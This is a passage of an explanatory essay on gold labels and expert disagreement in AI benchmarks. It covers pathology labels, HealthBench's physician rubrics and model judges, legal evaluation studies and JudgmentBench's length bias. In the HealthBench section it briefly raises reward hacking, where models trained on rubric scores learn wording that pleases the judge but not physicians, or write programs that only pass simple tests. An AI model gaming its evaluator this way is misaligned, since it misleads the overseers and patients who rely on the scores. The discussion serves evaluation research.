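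Elangovan and colleagues discuss an earlier paper by Richie, Grover and Tsui that used simulations to argue against a ceiling. In one simulation, models reached an F1 of 67% where humans reached 57%. Elangovan and colleagues accept that this can happen but think it means little. They calculate that on 100 films with *p* at 0.6, a reader has a 97% chance of scoring between 50% and 70%, so a ten-point lead could easily be luck. That is a fair objection to a small test. On several thousand films, luck would not explain such a lead, though a tendency to copy the raters' shared habits still might.

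### A biopsy also needs a reader

We can test whether a model has surpassed its raters by comparing both with stronger evidence, as the skin-cancer studies did with biopsies. But pathologists have to interpret the biopsied tissue, and they disagree too. Lionetti and colleagues cite a study of 60 melanoma cases in three Spanish hospitals in which the pathologists' average kappa was around 0.5, lower than the 0.69 for the two obstetricians in the earlier example. Some of the melanoma labels that the dermatologists in Cino and colleagues' study failed to match may therefore have depended on which pathologist read the slide.

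Pathologists stain breast cancer tissue to show how much of a protein called HER2 the tumour cells carry, and grade the result 0, 1+, 2+ or 3+. The result helps doctors decide on drug treatment. In *Augmented interpretation of HER2, ER, and PR in breast cancer*, pathologists fully agreed on the grade for 99 of 201 cancers (49.3%) and partly agreed on another 99. They agreed most often on the strongest staining, fully agreeing on 73.5% of cancers with a consensus grade of 3+.

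Agreement also depends on the disease. *Inter-observer variability between general pathologists and a specialist in breast pathology* reports good agreement on high-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, in which very abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts, but only moderate agreement on the low-grade form. Biopsy labels can therefore be more reliable for some patients than for others, even in the same test set.

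Researchers who need a gold label for breast tissue therefore go back to combining opinions. For *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology*, three expert pathologists read each biopsy independently and settled their disagreements by a modified Delphi method, a structured procedure for reaching a consensus. In *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures for Automated Differentiation*, three pathologists read 240 slides separately, then met several times to agree on a diagnosis for each. These labels rest on better evidence than a vote on an X-ray, because the pathologists could see the cells. But a program that matches all 240 labels has only been shown to agree with three people, who could all have misjudged the same slide.

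## HealthBench: physicians' criteria for medical advice

A patient who asks about leg cramps could get many different good replies, so evaluators can't score a reply against a single gold label, as they usually can with a diagnosis from a tissue sample. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, has a rubric for each conversation instead. Physicians listed what a good reply should and shouldn't contain, and a model judge checks the reply against each item on the list. These separate judgments replace the gold label, and physicians disagree about more than a fifth of them.

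### From criteria to a score

OpenAI made HealthBench's 5,000 conversations partly with software and partly by having people try to make models fail, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The users in these conversations include clinicians, patients and other lay people. HLTH (2025) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries worked on the benchmark, and that its rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, which physicians weighted by importance.

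The model answers the user's last message. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative values for errors and dangerous advice. The judge, GPT-4.1, reads the conversation, the reply and one criterion at a time, and decides whether the reply meets that criterion. The score is the total points for the criteria met, divided by the highest possible total.

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapts part of HealthBench for Japan and describes some of the original criteria for a user with leg cramps. Six of them show how the scoring works. Suppose a reply tells the user to get help at once if the pain is severe or there are signs of a blood clot, and mentions a lack of calcium, magnesium or potassium as a possible cause, but doesn't say to see a doctor within a few days if bad cramps persist.

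| Criterion (shortened) | Points | Met? | Points counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises immediate care for severe pain or signs of a clot | +10 | Yes | +10 |
| Advises care within a few days if severe cramps persist | +9 | No | 0 |
| Lists low calcium, magnesium or potassium as a cause | +5 | Yes | +5 |
| Fails to advise immediate care for severe pain or signs of a clot | −10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to advise care within a few days if severe cramps persist | −9 | Yes | −9 |
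| Recommends applying cold | −7 | No | 0 |

The reply earns 6 of a possible 24 points, or 25%. A full rubric has more criteria, about 13 on average in the Japanese set, so the real score would differ. The reply loses 18 points for the one missing piece of advice, because the fifth criterion repeats the second in negative form. Hisada and colleagues deleted both repeated criteria, which would raise the same reply's score to 15 out of 24, or 62.5%. Their reviewers also questioned the evidence for the mineral criterion and for the penalty on cold, but the team kept both.

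A model's overall score is its average over all conversations. A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that 60% of the replies were correct or safe. The criteria cover communication and completeness as well as accuracy, so the score combines facts that someone could look up with physicians' preferences about replies.

### Current scores, and scores for doctors

OpenAI has since released HealthBench Professional, which covers consultations, medical writing and research. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported length-adjusted scores of 63.4% for Astra, 60.9% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 60.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 52.1% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI designed the benchmark, ran the Claude models and used its own GPT-5.4 to judge their replies, so Astra's 2.5-point lead over Claude Fable 5 is weak evidence that it gives better medical advice.

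OpenAI also compared models with doctors. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that in tests from September 2024, physicians could improve a model's replies by editing them, but the replies they wrote unaided scored lowest. By April 2025, newer models outscored the physicians. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports OpenAI's more recent claim that GPT-5.4 beats doctors on HealthBench Professional even when the doctors have unlimited time and internet access.

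*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark, contains 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each. One group of physicians wrote replies to 285 cases, and an independent group marked them against the criteria. On average, the replies met only 10.19 of the 30 criteria (34%), and the median was 9.

The writers and markers came from one pool of 90 physicians, 80 of them residents still in specialist training, and another of 45 fully trained physicians. Because most were residents, the 34% can't be taken as the standard of experienced specialists. A plausible explanation for the low score is that a 30-item list contains much that a doctor wouldn't put in one reply. It seems unlikely that physicians at leading hospitals left out two-thirds of what patients needed.

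The 11 models that Zheng and colleagues tested met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria. A model judge graded their answers, so the comparison with the physicians is only rough. Models also tend to write long answers, which helps them meet more criteria on a checklist. When Hisada and colleagues compared two versions of a Japanese model, the newer version's replies were less than a quarter as long, and its score on the completeness criteria was about 25 percentage points lower.

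Zheng and colleagues used the physicians' average to set a threshold for a second score. A reply gets no credit for the first nine criteria it meets and an equal share of the credit for each of the other 21, so meeting 10 scores about 5% and meeting 20 about 52%. Since the physicians' median was 9, at least half of their replies would score zero. Zheng and colleagues warn against treating the threshold as a standard for clinical safety. Unlike HealthBench, their benchmark also weights every criterion equally, so missing a warning about a dangerous symptom lowers the score as much as omitting a courtesy.

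They also removed cases on which three leading models met more than half the criteria. As with Humanity's Last Exam, this may have raised the share of faulty criteria.

### How often physicians disagree

OpenAI had physicians check replies against 34 criteria that recur across many conversations, and published their verdicts. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case is one reply to one conversation, marked on one criterion. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the cases.

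Borgohain and Mariathas examined where the differences came from. They counted "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, then divided the variance, a measure of how far the verdicts spread around their average, into three parts. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4%, because some physicians are a little stricter than others, and the criterion for 15.8%, because some criteria are easier to meet. Neither explains the remaining 81.8%, called the residual.

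Because the physician share is small, a developer could not remove most of the splits by replacing a few harsh markers. Leaving out the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Borgohain and Mariathas also found no reliable difference between any two medical specialties.

They interpret the residual as physicians' differing reactions to particular cases, plus each physician's own inconsistency. But their statistical model has no term for the case, so the residual also includes real differences between cases. For example, if physicians marked many replies on a single criterion, always agreed, and found that half the replies met it, neither the physician nor the criterion would explain any of the variance, and the residual would be 100%.

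The published totals allow a rough correction. Physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so the total variance is 0.77 × 0.23, or about 0.177. Pairs of physicians marking the same case disagreed 22% of the time. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance within cases is half that rate, or 0.11, which is 62% of the total. The other 38% is variance between cases, and subtracting the criterion's 15.8% leaves about 22%. So about 22 points of the 81.8% residual are real differences between cases that both physicians could see, and about 60 are disagreement.

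Even within those 60 points, it is unclear how much of the disagreement reflects considered judgment. In 94.1% of cases, exactly two physicians marked the reply. No physician marked the same case twice. A one-to-one split could mean that the profession is divided or that one of the two misread the reply. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists repeated their own earlier verdict on only 53% of breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality, so physicians' inconsistency with themselves could account for much of the disagreement.

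Borgohain and Mariathas also analysed the splits directly, and found that the criterion explained only 3.6–6.9% of the variation in whether physicians split. The remaining variation need not have causes specific to each case. If every case had the same 22% chance of a split, nothing about the cases would explain which ones split. They conclude that the limit on agreement is "largely structural", but establishing that would require repeat marking, which they name as the first priority for further work.

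### Missing facts and medical uncertainty

For 8,526 of the cases, a separate panel of physicians had recorded whether the conversation involved uncertainty, and what kind. Uncertainty is reducible when the question is ambiguous or leaves out needed information, such as the child's age when a parent asks about a dose, and irreducible when medicine has no settled answer.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians split | Odds of a split, compared with no uncertainty |
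|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Some reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

The odds of a split are the share of cases with a split divided by the share without one. They are 28/72, or 0.39, for reducible uncertainty and 13.2/86.8, or 0.15, for no uncertainty, so the odds are about 2.55 times as high with reducible uncertainty.

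Physicians who know that the evidence is unsettled can still agree that a good reply should say so, which may explain why medical uncertainty made no difference. But when a fact about the patient is missing, one physician may assume a healthy adult and another a frail one, and the same reply can be right for the first patient and dangerous for the second.

The type of uncertainty still explains only about 3.4% of the variation in splits. Physicians agreed on 72% of the cases with missing or ambiguous information and 87% of the others, so the best guess for any case of either type is that they will agree. The two groups of conversations may also differ in other ways. A better test would add the missing fact to a randomly chosen half of the incomplete conversations and have physicians mark replies to both halves. Until someone does that, fuller conversations are a promising but unproven way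 to reduce disagreement.

### What agreement with the model judge means

OpenAI reports that GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as often as physicians agree with one another, with both rates ranging from 55% to 75%. That is a good reason to use a model judge for a benchmark with tens of thousands of criteria, since no team of doctors could grade every new model's answers.

The judge can agree with physicians as often as they agree with each other and still be wrong. It may also make different kinds of mistakes. Individual physicians' mistakes partly cancel out over many replies, but any bias in a single judge affects every reply. If the judge gives too much credit to confident wording, for example, a larger test won't correct the error.

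Hisada and colleagues found evidence of such consistent differences when they tested nine judge set-ups on the same 77 replies. Two physicians had marked each reply, and a group had settled their disagreements. All nine set-ups gave lower average scores than the settled labels, by about 5 points for the most lenient and 22 for the harshest. That 17-point range is larger than the 11-point gap between the top and bottom models in OpenAI's HealthBench Professional results. Scores from different judges therefore aren't comparable, although a judge that is equally harsh on every model won't change the ranking.

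Disagreement among physicians caps how well a judge can agree with individual physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that it caps how well a judge can do overall, but a judge may agree better with a settled label, as a model can with a majority vote on X-rays. In the Japanese data, the two physicians agreed on 75.6% of verdicts (a kappa of 0.51), with an F1 of 0.76. The best judge reached an F1 of 0.85 against the settled labels, compared with 0.86 and 0.90 for the two physicians, whose verdicts had helped set those labels. On 52 of the original HealthBench cases, where the labels were individual verdicts, judges reached an F1 of only about 0.67, and physicians reached 0.73 with one another.

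Even a perfect judge would check only what the rubric mentions. A reply that recommends a harmful dose of a drug loses no points for it if no criterion covers that drug. Eight of the 79 Japanese cases inherited a catch-all criterion that the reply "has no factually incorrect information". One reviewer called this criterion impossible to judge, because the judge must check every statement in the reply.

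The agreement figures also come from replies by models that had not been trained to score well with the judge. Hisada and colleagues note that developers increasingly use rubric scores as rewards in training. A model trained that way could learn wording that scores well with the judge but not with a physician, much as Wen and colleagues' models learned to write programs that passed simple tests. To check for this, developers would need physicians to mark a fresh sample of replies after training.

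### Right in Brazil, wrong in Japan

Hisada and colleagues started with 79 HealthBench consultations and a plain machine translation of their rubrics. GPT-5.5 drafted changes for Japan, a specialist accepted or rewrote each one, and two other physicians reviewed the results. The changes included replacing foreign emergency numbers, drugs, insurance rules and treatment guidelines.

One conversation about acute chest pain was originally in Brazilian Portuguese. Claude Opus 5.5 told the Japanese user to call 119 for an ambulance and not to drive. Its reply scored 0.84 with the Japanese rubric but 0.51 with the translated one, partly because the translated criteria listed Brazil's emergency numbers and penalised the reply for not telling the user to take aspirin. Eighteen models each wrote three replies to this conversation. None of the 54 met the translated criterion for calling an ambulance,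 worth 9 points, but 48 met the Japanese version.

The original criterion was correct for a user in Brazil. The right answer depends on where the patient lives, and a rubric has to record that. This case therefore doesn't involve a disagreement between doctors or a mistake by one of them.

Average scores barely showed the problem. The adapted rubrics raised the models' mean score by only 0.027 and left their ranking much the same. But when the researchers marked identical replies with both versions, the verdict changed for 17.7% of the reworded criteria. It also changed for 7.3% of the unchanged criteria, because the judge was inconsistent. Some changes raised a score and others lowered it, so they partly cancelled out in the average.

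The review also found faults in HealthBench itself, which accounted for about a third of the 67 flagged criteria. In one conversation, a breastfeeding mother who took an antidepressant asked how to feel less groggy. One criterion awarded 7 points for suggesting that she split or skip doses, while another deducted 10 for recommending such changes before she had consulted her psychiatrist. Several physicians had contributed criteria, and nobody had reconciled them. The Japanese team changed the +7 to −10 because stopping an antidepressant without supervision can cause withdrawal symptoms or a relapse.

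Another criterion deducted 8 points for telling a caller to follow the emergency dispatcher's instructions, which is good advice. A third read, in full, "Uses heavily technical terms like." These are clearly label errors, but they can't be used to estimate HealthBench's error rate because the 79 consultations are not a random sample.

### Grading against guidelines

Borgohain and Mariathas cite an argument by Mutisya and colleagues that benchmarks built on expert opinion may increase disagreement, and that evaluators should instead base gold labels on clinical guidelines with recorded versions. Anyone who doubted a label could then look up the passage behind it, and evaluators could update the label when the guideline changed. A guideline might also have settled whether the mother's rubric should reward or penalise skipping a dose.

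But guidelines can lag behind the evidence, and rubrics can lag behind guidelines. The Japanese rubrics draw on hypertension guidelines from 2025 and a vaccination policy from 2026, so an up-to-date reply could be marked wrong under a rubric written a few years earlier. Guidelines also differ between countries, so Hisada and colleagues had to replace the American stages of high blood pressure with the Japanese ones, and neither set is right for every patient.

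Gaps in the guidelines may be the biggest obstacle. A guideline can specify when a positive stool test should lead to a colonoscopy, but it's much less likely to settle how many questions to ask a worried parent before giving advice. Borgohain and Mariathas had three AI models classify HealthBench's recurring criteria. By majority vote, the models classed about 70% as normative, meaning that they call for a value judgment. The models agreed only moderately, so the percentage is uncertain, but many of the criteria clearly go beyond what a guideline could settle.

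Guidelines also wouldn't remove all of the 22.5% disagreement, because the physicians who disagreed were already using the same written criterion and differed over whether a reply met it. More precise criteria might help somewhat, but differences in the criteria's wording and the length of the replies explained only about 1% of the variation in disagreement.

Evaluators can combine published guidelines with physicians' judgment. In Zheng and colleagues' study, physicians consulted guidelines and local practice when they wrote criteria, and senior clinicians then audited about a fifth of the cases. If evaluators also recorded the guideline, country and date behind each criterion, or noted that it rested on physicians' judgment, they could report the two kinds of score separately. Readers could then tell whether a model had lost points for contradicting a published standard or for giving advice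 that other physicians might have accepted.

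## Legal work: checkable citations and contested judgment

Lawyers, like physicians, mix facts that anyone can look up with judgments that colleagues may dispute. A legal memo might cite a court decision and conclude that the client would win. A reader with access to a law library can check whether the decision exists, whether it is still good law, and whether it says what the memo claims, so a gold label for the citation can be almost as firm as one for a calculation. Trained lawyers who read the same memo may disagree about whether the client would win, so a gold label for that conclusion usually records somebody's opinion.

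### What a reader can look up

Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, asked four lawyers how they review an answer. They said they split it into separate assertions, check each one against the source, consider whether it is relevant to the question, and look for serious omissions. In one example, an answer about a contract correctly stated that the customer had 45 days to pay an invoice, but omitted the supplier's right to suspend its services if payment was late. Splitting answers up also seems to make reviewers more consistent. Nagl (2026), in *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*, a survey of how people and models grade legal writing, reports that agreement on correctness in the LeMAJ study rose from 0.77 to 0.88 when the experts marked separate assertions.

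In the best-known test of legal research tools, *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put just over 200 queries to three commercial tools and to GPT-4. The commercial tools retrieved documents from a legal database before answering, which their vendors presented as a protection against invented citations. The researchers graded the answers by hand and counted one as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. The commercial tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the queries, and GPT-4, which had no database, on 43%. Anyone who opened the sources would have seen that one tool applied a test for abortion restrictions that the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022, and that another attributed a statement to the federal bankruptcy rules that isn't in them.

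Those rates describe products from 2024, not current ones. A newer test, Legal Research Bench, scores research answers to 413 questions on US law against yes-or-no criteria written by attorneys, so its results can't be compared directly with the earlier hallucination rates. Nagl reports that model judges agreed with the majority verdict of three attorneys with a kappa of 0.71 to 0.73, while the attorneys agreed with one another with a kappa of 0.64. As with the X-rays, a majority verdict is easier to match than an individual one, so the higher kappa doesn't show that the model judges are more reliable than the attorneys.

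A current model can avoid inventing references when it is given the document. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, gave GPT-5.4 the facts of freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked it to assess whether the state had violated the applicant's rights. Every paragraph number the model cited existed. But it cited about 21 paragraphs per case, compared with about 13 in the Court's own reasoning, so many were not ones the Court had relied on. The researchers also supplied a list of relevant precedents, so the model did not have to do the search that had caused trouble for the 2024 tools.

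### How often legal raters agree

Courts sometimes apply a rule without naming it. Article 2274 of the French Civil Code, for example, presumes good faith, and a judge may apply it by writing that a growing rent debt doesn't prove bad faith. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026) collected 1,015 pairs, each with a passage from a French judgment and an article of the Code. Two legally trained team members, A and B, independently judged whether the passage applied the article.

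| | B: applied | B: not applied |
|---|---|---|
| A: applied | 425 | 83 |
| A: not applied | 256 | 251 |

They agreed on 676 pairs, or 66.6%. A said "applied" for 50% of the pairs and B for 67%, so random verdicts at those rates would agree half the time:

κ = (0.666 − 0.500) / (1 − 0.500) = 0.33

A third expert settled the 339 disputes and chose "not applied" in 314 of them, which made this expert stricter than either colleague. The benchmark therefore has 450 positive labels, but a different adjudicator could have produced any number from 425 to 764.

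These passages were unusually hard because OpenAI's o3 had already classified each one as applying the article, so the sample contained few obvious negatives. Floro and colleagues report that two-thirds of their best classifier's false positives fell on disputed pairs. But disputed pairs made up 56% of all negatives (314 of 565), so the classifier was only about 1.6 times as likely to err on a disputed negative as on an undisputed one.

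Some disagreement arises because one rater is stricter than another. For *AIReg-Bench*, by Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026), a language model wrote 120 descriptions of fictional AI systems. Three legal experts, from a team of six, scored each description from 1 to 5 for how likely the system was to comply with an article of the EU's AI Act. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651. One expert tended to score about 0.9 points low and another 0.6 points high, and excluding both would have raised alpha to 0.786. Marino and colleagues kept both experts' scores, which was sensible, since the strictest reader may have understood the Act best.

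The gold label for each description is the median of the three experts' scores. One credit-scoring system received 1, 5 and 5, so its label is 5, and a model that answered 1 would be four points off despite agreeing with one of the experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the median on 113 of the 120 descriptions. This is good evidence that it can predict how such a panel will score a system, but the experts' disagreements limit what the result proves about compliance.

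Lawyers agree much more closely when a court has already settled the issues. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) turned Korean judgments into lists of issues with the court's conclusion on each. Two groups of lawyers then checked whether 44 AI answers covered each issue and reached the court's conclusion. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.87. The study excluded judgments that depended on a judge's discretion, and the lawyers only had to match an answer to a known ruling. They might have disagreed far more if they had decided the cases themselves.

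### When 97% agreement gives a kappa of 0.14

Raina and colleagues had three senior law students mark 60 of GPT-5.4's analyses. The students recorded whether each analysis included four steps: whether the state had interfered with free expression, and whether the interference was lawful, had a legitimate aim, and was necessary in a democratic society. All three agreed on 229 of the 240 items, and agreement averaged 97% across pairs of students. But Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was only 0.14.

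As with the checklist for medical records, which also combined 97% agreement with a very low kappa, nearly all the marks were the same. The published figures fit about 13 "absent" marks out of 720. Two people who tick "absent" at random 1.8% of the time will agree on about 96.45% of items, and the students agreed on 96.94%:

κ = (0.9694 − 0.9645) / (1 − 0.9645) = 0.14

Raina and colleagues call the low kappa a known artefact of such lopsided ratings and conclude that agreement was strong. That is only partly right, because kappa can be high even when absences are rare. If all three students had marked the same four steps absent and one student had also marked a fifth, the total would still have been 13 marks. Agreement would have risen only from 97% to 99.7%, but kappa would have been 0.92. The actual kappa was low because the students rarely marked the same step absent. If the estimate of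 13 marks is right, there was no step that all three marked absent.

The labels are therefore good evidence that GPT-5.4 usually includes the four steps, but they don't reliably show which analyses lack one. The kappa is also uncertain, because with so few absences, a handful of different marks would change it greatly.

To check the filter, the French experts also judged 100 pairs that o3 had rejected. Expert A labeled all 100 "not applied" and expert B labeled 98 that way, so they agreed on 98% of the pairs but had a kappa of exactly 0. On the harder pairs, they had agreed only 66.6% of the time, but their kappa was higher, at 0.33. The difference presumably reflects the mix of cases rather than a change in their ability to read a judgment.

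### Do hard cases have a right answer?

Legal philosophers disagree about whether a question has a right answer when lawyers have all read carefully and are still divided.

H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), argued that legal rules have a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of doubtful cases. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly applies to a car, but less clearly to roller skates or an electric toy car. Hart thought that existing law doesn't settle such cases, so the judge has to choose, sensibly or foolishly, rather than discover an answer that was already there.

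Ronald Dworkin disagreed. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he argued that judges are bound by principles as well as rules, and that even a hard case normally has a right answer, the one that the best justification of the existing law supports. One of his examples is *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), in which a man had murdered his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the New York court refused him the inheritance on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. Dworkin accepted that nobody may be able to prove to everyone's satisfaction which answer is right, but he thought a right answer could exist without such proof.

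If Hart is right, a single gold label makes sense in the core, but in the penumbra it only records a choice, so evaluators should accept every defensible answer there or leave the question out. Under German examination law, according to Nagl, examiners may not mark a defensible and consistently argued solution as wrong, although they may give it fewer points if the argument is weak.

Scoring is harder when a candidate's answer to one question determines whether a later question arises. In one of Nagl's examples, question A is worth 4 points and question B is worth 6, but B arises only if the candidate answers A in a particular way. A candidate who defensibly answers A the other way never reaches B. Marking that script out of 10 penalizes a legally defensible answer, but marking it out of 4 could give full marks for much less work.

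If Dworkin is right, evaluators who leave out a hard question discard one that has an answer. The gold label can be correct or mistaken, but a majority vote is only evidence of which. A lone dissenter may have the better argument. Evaluators would need to record the reasons for each label so that others could challenge them.

This difference matters for a study Nagl describes, in which three examiners marked the same Thai bar exam answers under rules that left some points open. On those points, 22 of 26 model judges scored in or near the majority's reading, and none reproduced a defensible minority reading. On Hart's account, the model judges missed a permissible view, while on Dworkin's they were mistaken only if the minority was right, which a majority among the examiners can't settle.

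Agreement figures can't show which theory is right, because both philosophers expected competent lawyers to disagree. Not every dispute belongs in Hart's penumbra, either. Floro and colleagues compare their disputed pairs to the penumbra, but their experts had to decide what a judge had done in a passage, not what the Code required. At least 173 of the 339 disputes (256 − 83) also arose because B was more willing to say "applied". Clearer instructions might have removed many of them.

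### Winning in court

A court's ruling is public and authoritative, but it is a poor gold label for the quality of the lawyers' written arguments, or briefs. As *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains, the ruling also depends on the facts, the judge's sympathies and how clearly the law favours one side, so the better brief can lose.

Suppose the facts and the law decide 80 of 100 cases whatever the briefs say, and the better brief wins the other 20. If each side is equally likely to have the better brief, the winner will have written it in 40 of the 80 cases and all of the other 20. A reader who could always identify the better brief would therefore pick the winner's brief only 60% of the time.

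Predicting a case's outcome correctly is also a poor test of a model's reasoning. In Raina and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 predicted the Court's ruling correctly in 77% to 82% of 22 cases, depending on its instructions. Always predicting a violation would have scored 77%. The students' ratings of an analysis's thoroughness had almost no correlation with whether its prediction was right (r = 0.08), though with so few cases the study could have missed a modest relationship.

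The model sometimes lacked facts that the Court had. In *Tergek v Türkiye*, which concerned printouts sent to a prisoner, the Court accepted that the restriction had a legal basis because neither side disputed it. GPT-5.4, which hadn't seen the parties' submissions, suggested that the restriction was unlawful. That disagreement is weak evidence of bad reasoning.

### JudgmentBench: rubrics against comparisons

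Yang and colleagues studied whether lawyers judge legal writing better with a rubric or by comparing two pieces. Neither method can serve as the gold label for testing the other, so they designed the material to have an expected answer.

The 30 tasks came from a private benchmark owned by Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers. They included drafting questions for a client interview and rewriting an indemnity clause in the client's favour. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 50 answers to each task at each of three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate". The instructions differed only in the level specified for six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance.

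Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience assessed the results. Eleven worked at large American law firms, and a data company recruited the rest. On each task, a lawyer either scored three answers, one from each level, with an expert-written rubric or compared the same three answers in pairs, with no ties allowed. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| Measure | Comparisons | Rubrics |
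|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate of the higher-level answer | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The win rate is the share of pairs in which lawyers preferred the answer from the higher level or gave it a higher score, with tied scores counting as half. The rank correlation compares the intended order with the order from the pooled assessments of all the lawyers who assessed a task. It is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

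Pooling explains why the rank correlations are so much further apart than the win rates. About 17 lawyers compared the answers to each task. If each independently prefers the higher level 67% of the time, the majority will prefer it about 93% of the time. Nagl describes a 1968 study that found the same effect when 17 law professors graded the same essays. The reliability of one professor's grade was 0.58, while the reliability of the average of all 17 grades was 0.96.

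The comparisons show little shared judgment beyond a general preference for the higher levels. Pairs of lawyers who compared the same levels on the same task chose the same level 55.3% of the time. If every lawyer had independently chosen the higher level 66.9% of the time, pairs would have agreed 55.7% of the time. But most pairs had seen different versions of the answers, so the 55.3% figure doesn't measure agreement about identical texts.

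### Quality or its appearance

The order that the lawyers recovered also matched answer length. In 99.3% of the comparisons, the higher-level answer was the longer one, and an "excellent" answer was typically about twice as long as an "intermediate" one. Always picking the longer answer would have given a win rate of 99.3%, far above the lawyers' 66.9%.

The "excellent" answers had been longer than the lower-level ones. To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues kept the "excellent" answers and had the model write new lower-level answers that were longer still. Twelve of the lawyers returned and made 300 comparisons, each matched to one they had made before. The win rate of the "excellent" answers fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

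To separate the two influences, they assumed that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it. If L is the effect of length and Q is everything else, then

0.5 + Q + L = 0.703 and 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

This gives 13.3 percentage points for L and 7.0 for Q, so length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage over chance. With the lengths balanced, the "excellent" answer would win about 57% of the time. The estimate is imprecise, since the share due to everything else could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 57%. A longer answer may also win for a good reason, such as covering an exception that the shorter one omits. The new answers may have differed from the old ones in more than length.

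Another reason to doubt that the intended order reflects legal quality is that the most experienced lawyers had the weakest preference for the higher levels. Those with at least 20 years in practice chose the higher-level answer 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The senior group had only seven lawyers, so the difference may be due to chance, but it isn't what one would expect if the "excellent" answers were plainly better law.

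Claude Opus 4.8 chose the higher level 89% of the time, far more often than the lawyers did. The model may be responding to the length and style that an earlier Claude model produced when asked for excellence. That explanation is simpler than concluding that Opus 4.8 judges legal work better than the lawyers, which would follow if the intended order were a sound gold label.

The instructions didn't ask Claude Opus 4.6 to make legal errors at any level, such as citing an overruled case or misreading a clause, though it may have made some by accident. JudgmentBench therefore can't show whether comparisons help lawyers catch a serious mistake. One of the six qualities was a willingness to take firm positions, and in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, assertive writing made crowdworkers miss more factual errors.

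This also changes how to read the rubrics' poor result. In about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria, answers from different levels earned the same points. The rubrics may have missed real differences in depth and judgment, or the answers may have had much the same legal content, in which case the equal scores were correct.

A better test would insert known mistakes into otherwise good answers while keeping length and style the same. Lawyers would then assess each pair using both rubrics and pairwise choices, and the gold label would rest on a source anyone could check. Enguehard and colleagues did part of this when they added 20 deliberately wrong or partly wrong answers to their test material, though they weren't comparing the two methods.

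### Rubrics in the wider record

Rubrics have done better in studies of real examinations. Nagl reports that on a German public-law mock exam, a scheme that allotted points to each part of the solution narrowed the spread between graders from 5.25 to 2.94 points on an 18-point scale. In a study of 205 student scripts from four American law-school finals, GPT-5 tracked the professors' grades more closely when it had their rubrics, and adding pairwise comparisons did not improve the match further. Students' answers differ in which issues they notice, and rubrics record this well. JudgmentBench's three levels may have differed much less in this way.

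The choice between comparisons and rubrics also depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Comparisons can rank a set of memos, but they don't show whether even the top one is good. They also don't give the writer reasons for the result, which German examination candidates have a right to receive. A rubric gives a score and shows the points for each criterion, so someone who thinks a criterion is wrong can challenge it.

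Grading by rubric can still miss an error serious enough to decide the result. Nagl describes a study in which models wrote three judgments for a Polish public-procurement exam. A model judge that had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis scored them between 85 and 90 out of 100. The official committee scored them between 8 and 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors.

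## Business and finance: when the check is another preference

An investment memo contains figures that anyone can recalculate and a recommendation on which two good analysts might disagree. In GDPval, a prominent test of AI on office work, professionals compare a model's memo with a person's and choose the one they prefer, without scoring the figures and the recommendation separately. Developers have usually already trained the model on people's preferences, so this check can share the weakness it is meant to expose. Some finance questions have answers that can be calculated, and experiments with those questions show when a model judge can detect a mistake.

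### How GDPval turns jobs into tasks

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it includes the occupations that earn the most in total wages and consist mainly of computer work. An occupation counted as computer work if GPT-4o classed at least 60% of its tasks as digital, with more weight for frequent and important tasks.

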